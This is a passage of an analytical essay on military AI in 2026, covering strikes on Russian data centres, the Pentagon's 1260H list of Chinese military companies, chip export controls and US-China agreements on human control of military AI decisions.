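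On the public evidence, the Yandex strikes do not meet the first test. Retaliation would not make them lawful, because Article 52 also forbids reprisals against civilian objects. The same rule applies to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres, which came first. Ukraine would find it harder to justify striking the Sber site, because an unfinished building has no current military use and Ukraine would need good evidence of a planned one. Either government could have secret evidence that would change this assessment.

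The strikes also harmed civilians. They disrupted glucose monitoring services that people with diabetes rely on. Some people could not access the money in their Yandex accounts, and one told reporters that they had no money left for food. No deaths have been publicly linked to these outages. One woman died in the drone attack on Balakovo, but the bank said that none of its employees was hurt.

### How military customers change the risk

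A cloud company that runs military work in a building shared with civilian customers could make that building a target. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that data centres supporting the Pentagon's main cloud contract are lawful targets. Microsoft already keeps some military work separate, in two cloud regions in Iowa and Virginia reserved for the Pentagon. But Google says that the Pentagon uses both Google's ordinary public cloud and networks cut off from the internet. An enemy could not easily tell which buildings did military work, and a cloud company may not always know what a customer is running.

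An Amazon data centre in Indiana housed some of the chips used to train Anthropic's Claude, which American forces later used in the war with Iran. Past training does not make the site a target, but Kalpouzos thinks it could become one if engineers there were improving the model for military operations, for example by refining how it classifies objects. A company that keeps updating its military models might therefore expose a training site that also serves civilians to attack.

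The PLA's known uses of DeepSeek create less of this risk. When a unit runs a downloaded model on its own closed network, that network becomes a possible target, but DeepSeek's data centres do not. For the same reason, Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that armies use separate facilities where they can. South Korea has a dedicated military data centre, and Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modular ones. States have a legal duty to take feasible steps of this kind to protect their own civilians. But Israel argues that state-owned data centres cannot match the big cloud companies' computing power, so separation has a military drawback.

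### Attacks on computing power as a way to compete

The October strikes suggest that a country can damage a rival's AI industry cheaply. Sber's unfinished centre was due for completion in 2030 at a cost of 122 billion roubles ($1.4 billion), and long-range drones cost a tiny fraction of that. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia "far behind in the AI race". That may be true of large language models if the supercomputers stay offline for long. The strikes probably did much less damage to Russia's military AI, because most of the AI its army uses in combat runs on small computers inside drones.

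Russia increased the damage by requiring companies to store Russian citizens' data in Russia. According to a market source whom Feoktistov cites, 80 to 90% of commercial data centre capacity is in the European part of the country, which is closest to Ukraine. Ukraine had copied critical data to servers in allied European countries, which limited the harm from Russian strikes. Russia would have to attack a NATO member to destroy those copies.

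Storing data abroad can also spread a war. The Emirates and Bahrain were hosting an American company's servers when Iran attacked. UNIDIR warns that a country trying to cut off an enemy's computing power might bomb neutral states far from the fighting. Governments setting data rules therefore have to weigh the risk of concentrating data at home against the danger to countries that host it.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

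*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the vulnerability of data centres could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief, and Alexandr Wang had urged Trump only weeks earlier to win the "AI war". Under what the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain lasting dominance by building AI far more capable than people. They could start with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would seek such dominance. The paper recommends building large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

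The name recalls nuclear deterrence, in which a country threatens to retaliate if it is attacked. This plan instead threatens a country that has attacked nobody, over something it might soon build. Peter Wildeford (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubted that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough or rely on sabotage to stop it. Analysts at RAND have also questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons.

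The attacks of 2026 support the plan's premise that data centres are easy to damage, but they also support Wildeford's doubts. Weeks after the Sasovo strike, outsiders could not tell whether Ukraine had damaged the supercomputers. If Yandex's account is true, the company saved all three and moved them within 19 days. A state trying to stop a dangerous training run would need to know whether its attack had worked, and might bomb again if it was unsure.

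The threat of retaliation did not stop Russia from attacking Ukrainian data centres, or Iran from attacking Amazon's. But these countries were already at war, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether the United States and China would deter each other in peacetime. Both have nuclear weapons, which would make bombing the other's data centres far more dangerous than anything Ukraine did to Yandex. Covert sabotage would be less risky but harder to recognise, and a laboratory might blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

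Governments that fear such attacks will want to guard, hide or scatter their companies' computers. Posting soldiers outside a commercial data centre would give an enemy one more reason to suspect military work inside, though it would not by itself make the data centre a lawful target.

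## Can blacklists, sanctions or agreements slow the race?

The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" limits what those companies can sell to the US military, but it doesn't stop them from selling to the PLA. Export controls on chips do more to slow a rival. They have raised Russia's costs and blocked legal sales of Nvidia's best chips in China, but they work poorly against the cheap chips in drones and hardly at all against AI models that anyone can download. China and the United States have started to make agreements about military AI. These cover how people use the technology and how the two governments warn each other of accidents, but don't limit how much AI either side can build.

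### Who belongs on the 1260H list

Congress first asked for a list of Chinese military companies in 1999, but the Pentagon took more than two decades to start one, according to O'Keeffe (2026), in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies*, a Bloomberg report. The current list takes its name from Section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act. A law firm's guide for clients, WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*, sets out the legal test. The Pentagon must determine three things about a company:

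1. It has a tie to the Chinese state. The PLA, a security agency or one of several other government bodies owns it, controls it or has an affiliation with it, directly or indirectly. Alternatively, it contributes to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion.
2. It provides commercial services, manufactures, produces or exports.
3. It operates in the United States, directly or indirectly.

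The test for state ties is very broad because an affiliation is enough. Baidu is listed partly for its affiliation with the industry ministry, and a large Chinese technology company can hardly avoid dealing with the ministry that regulates it. The drug-services company WuXi AppTec is listed partly because the Pentagon considers it "indirectly affiliated" with the PLA. O'Keeffe notes that the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with an American presence.

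But the list is a poor guide to which companies supply the PLA, because it cannot include those that do no business in the United States. In June 2026 the Pentagon removed ten entities because it had determined that none of them operated there.

### The February draft and the June list

In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new version of the list and took it down within minutes, without explanation. People familiar with the matter later told Bloomberg that defence officials removed it after a senior White House official called to complain that it had dropped two memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC. National security officials in the Trump administration thought this would wrongly suggest that the United States no longer saw the companies as a threat, shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. They also feared that it would help the two companies compete with the American chip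 maker Micron and its South Korean rivals, Samsung and SK Hynix.

The Pentagon published the final version on 8 June, restoring the two chip makers and leaving the rest much the same. It lists 188 entities, according to the Associated Press report *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026). The 65 additions included 17 parent companies, among them Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and the robot maker Unitree, and 48 subsidiaries of companies already on the list. *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive, and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, describes the list's steady expansion beyond traditional defence companies and state-owned enterprises.

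If Bloomberg's sources are right, diplomacy and competition in memory chips, as well as military ties, influenced the list. Chinese officials therefore have some reason to see it as a trade measure.

### What a listing forbids

At first the list only embarrassed the companies on it, though it also encouraged some American businesses to reconsider dealing with them. Congress has since attached several restrictions:

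- Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or one that it controls.
- From 30 June 2027 the Pentagon may not buy a listed company's goods or services through other suppliers either. Components inside a larger product are exempt.
- The Pentagon may not give certain contracts to a company that also employs a listed company's lobbyists.
- Other rules restrict purchases of 3D printers and AI applications.

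A listing doesn't stop private American companies or consumers from dealing with a Chinese company. Airbnb can keep using Alibaba's Qwen models, and Americans can still buy Alibaba's shares. The share purchases could later be banned, because a recent law requires the president to report within two years on whether any listed company belongs on a separate Treasury list of companies whose shares Americans may not trade.

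Investors reacted calmly, with Alibaba's American shares down 1% and Baidu's down 2.1% on the afternoon of the announcement. But investors had had four months' warning from the withdrawn draft, so these falls probably understate what the listing cost the companies.

The law does not stop Alibaba from selling its technology to the PLA. The list can slow the PLA only indirectly, if companies decide their American business is worth more than military work at home or if the listing leads to tougher measures.

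### Lawsuits and Beijing's response

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in a federal court in San Jose, California, about two weeks after the announcement. It argued that the decision had "no basis in fact or law" and that the Pentagon had not followed a fair process. According to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026), the company called its listing "arbitrary and capricious", the standard legal phrase for an agency decision that a court should overturn. WuXi AppTec had already sued in Washington on 11 June, blaming "political pressure". Baidu and BYD also rejected their listings.

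The lawsuits are unlikely to succeed. WilmerHale noted in June that the Pentagon had so far defended its 1260H decisions successfully, under a standard that generally favours federal agencies. Anthropic won against the Pentagon in the same federal district that August, but under a law that requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which is much harder for the Pentagon to show than an affiliation.

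John McEntee, a former Trump official who lobbies for Tencent, told Bloomberg that the logic behind the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies would make Ford and General Motors American military companies. The comparison has some force, even though McEntee was defending a client. China could make a far stronger public case for listing Google than the Pentagon has made for listing Baidu, because Google openly supplies the Pentagon.

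China's foreign ministry accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and promised "necessary measures". On 22 June Beijing announced sanctions on ten American companies with military ties. Tang does not describe these sanctions as a response to the list, and the timing alone doesn't show that they were.

### How chip controls work

Export controls restrict the sale of particular products, while sanctions usually restrict dealings with particular companies or people. Under the American chip controls, a seller needs a government licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The United States wants to limit how many powerful models Chinese developers can train and run, and therefore what the PLA can get from them. It restricts sales to the whole country because civilian developers and armed forces use the same chips, which would make a ban on military use alone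 very hard to enforce.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the most advanced chip Chinese customers can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, a tier below the company's best, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, at which it was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending his government's policy, but the small number of orders suggests that China may accept slower progress now to depend less on American suppliers, which would eventually make the controls less useful.

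Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department took steps to restrict the chips in such data centres. Four days later Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed", but it was too soon to know whether the new rules worked.

### Where the controls leak

Russia has been under much stricter controls than China since 2022, but it still gets chips. Kontur reports that about $4 billion in export-controlled chips have reached Russia since then, from more than 6,000 companies. That averages less than $700,000 per company, so blocking any one seller makes little difference. About 90% of Russia's microelectronics imports passed through China in 2023. The controls therefore depend heavily on Chinese cooperation, but China has little reason to help enforce American rules that resemble those it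 faces itself.

The controls still hurt Russia by doubling the price of restricted chips and delaying the arrival of new technology. They damage some projects more than others, because smugglers can supply a drone factory with small computers much more easily than they can discreetly buy the thousands of powerful chips that a Russian rival to ChatGPT would need.

Customs officers can seize chips, but they cannot stop people from downloading an open-weight model that is already on the internet. Putting Alibaba on an American blacklist does not take Qwen away from the Russian developers who have already adapted it. The United States could press Meta to stop publishing new models, but Chinese alternatives would remain. Users still need chips to run a downloaded model, though far fewer than its developer needed to train it.

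Sanctions on Russian AI companies have large gaps too. Of the 106 companies and institutions that Kontur identified, 38 are under no sanctions, and another 27 are under sanctions in only one jurisdiction. Nine are under sanctions in all four of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and Britain. Fifteen of the 34 developers of AI for drones, ground robots and weapon systems are under no sanctions, a slightly higher share than for the industry as a whole. Nine of the 13 developers of computer vision for surveillance are also under no sanctions.

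Kontur found that sanctions mostly cover long-established defence companies, while private developers that started or turned to military work during the war have mostly escaped them. The lists therefore lag behind an industry that small new suppliers can easily enter. By Kontur's own count, however, 68 of the 106 companies are under sanctions somewhere, so its introduction exaggerates in saying that most are not. Wider sanctions might achieve less than Kontur hopes, because a listing may barely affect a small drone maker that has no foreign assets and buys its chips from a local reseller.

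### Does a blacklist push a company towards its state?

A blacklist could create the military ties it is supposed to punish, because a company that loses foreign customers has to replace them, and its own government is an obvious candidate.

Some evidence supports this worry. Alibaba says it is losing backers in the United States and that the designation "casts a shadow over every US relationship the company maintains". If those relationships end, Alibaba has less to lose from military work. The worry also fits Charles Sun's argument that American chip controls make PLA suppliers such as Shanxi 100 Trust more dependent on the state. But Alibaba had a legal reason to stress the damage, and the state was already 100 Trust's market.

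So far, the best-known Chinese companies have tried to keep their American business. Alibaba and WuXi AppTec went to American courts, and Tencent, on the Pentagon's list since 2025, is trying to get off it. A newly discovered PLA contract would badly damage any of these efforts. Many military ties also developed without a blacklist. Baidu opened its laboratory with a military research institute eight years before the Pentagon listed it. Sanctions can't explain why so many private Russian developers turned to military work either, since most have never been sanctioned.

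A proper test would compare the military contracts of listed companies with those of similar unlisted ones, before and after the listing. CSET's study of PLA contract awards ends in December 2024, before the Pentagon listed Tencent, Alibaba or Baidu, so it doesn't allow that comparison. For now, the evidence leans slightly against the worry for companies with valuable business abroad, but it is less reassuring for companies that sell mainly in China.

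The design of the 1260H list also gives companies little reason to drop military work. None of the ten entities removed in June got off the list by doing so. A company listed for an affiliation with its own regulator can't easily end that affiliation.

### Why some weapons are easier to limit

Governments could try to agree on limits instead of restricting each other's companies. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines why states have managed to limit some weapons but not others. Dual use alone can't be the reason, because almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart. Vaynman and Volpe think two features matter most.

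How easily inspectors can catch cheating on an agreement depends partly on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to look at it much more closely.

The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe call this "integration", but they don't mean ties between companies and the state. Governments are less willing to allow inspections of technology found in every ship, aircraft and factory, because an inspector could learn a great deal from them, whereas a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.

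| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell military from civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Possible with close inspection: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Possible with limited inspection: warships, combat aircraft | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. Five cases fell into the worst category, and states reached an agreement in only one. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

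The Cold War is a good comparison because the United States and the Soviet Union managed to limit missiles but not satellites. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and easier to recognise. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

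Satellites became harder to tell apart over the same period. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but couldn't find an acceptable way to prove it. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while the satellite talks were making little progress, so poor relations alone don't explain the failure.

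Five cases are a small sample, and Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics and the balance of power matter too. Their 24 technologies did not include AI because they left out those that only improve other weapons, so their conclusion that controls on AI will face "insurmountable challenges" is a forecast.

### Models, chips and drones

AI models are especially hard to limit by agreement. An army can use the same model as a civilian company and turn it to military work by connecting it to different data. An inspector would need access to the army's classified networks to check how it used the model, and no major power is likely to allow that.

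Chips are relatively easy to count because they are physical objects, few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But an inspector who counted them still wouldn't know whether they were being used to train a shopping assistant or a targeting system. Governments could avoid this problem by limiting total computing power for every purpose, but this would also constrain their own civilian economies, which neither Beijing nor Washington seems ready to do. The limit would also miss the small chips that guide drones.

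Vaynman and Volpe put drones since 2006 in the category where arms control is hardest. Russia's Molniya drone, which began in volunteers' garages, shows why. A treaty might cover large combat drones such as China's TB-001, which are easier to recognise, but it would leave out most of the drones that Russia uses in Ukraine.

Close ties between AI companies and armed forces make agreements on military AI harder to verify. When Google runs Pentagon work in its ordinary public cloud, an inspector can't look for military work without also seeing what civilian customers are doing. Separate military data centres would make inspection easier.

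Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour where limits on a technology are impossible to check. Other states can respond to what a government does without inspecting its software, though they may only find out after the damage is done. Even behaviour can be difficult to judge when AI is involved. Ukrainian investigators recovered drones and their software after the attack in Zaporizhzhia, but analysts still disagreed about how autonomous Russian drones were.

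### What governments have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, so they gave up little by agreeing. The agreement also set no limits on how far AI could shape the warnings and advice a leader receives before deciding. A broader American declaration on responsible military AI, launched in 2023, had the support of more than 50 countries by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not joined.

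Trump and Xi went a little further when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House published almost the same text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

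An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Washington could explain before Beijing assumed it was an attack. But the channel would not slow development. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalled that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. According to the same report, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. This could help each side judge how careful the other is, provided they share the methods they actually use.

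Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump rejected global AI regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could be the most important agreement so far. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

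A ban on AI making any military decision alone would rule out a drone that picks its own target. The narrower rule would allow that drone if a person had ordered the operation, and would require little change from the Pentagon, whose operators already order the strikes they plan in Maven. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne contains only Bessent's account, with no agreed text and no Chinese confirmation. Bessent described no way to check that either side was keeping its word, and he said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models.

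It is unclear whether the round of AI talks planned for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Russia is not part of the AI talks, so even a strict agreement on human control would not cover the drones Russia uses in Ukraine.
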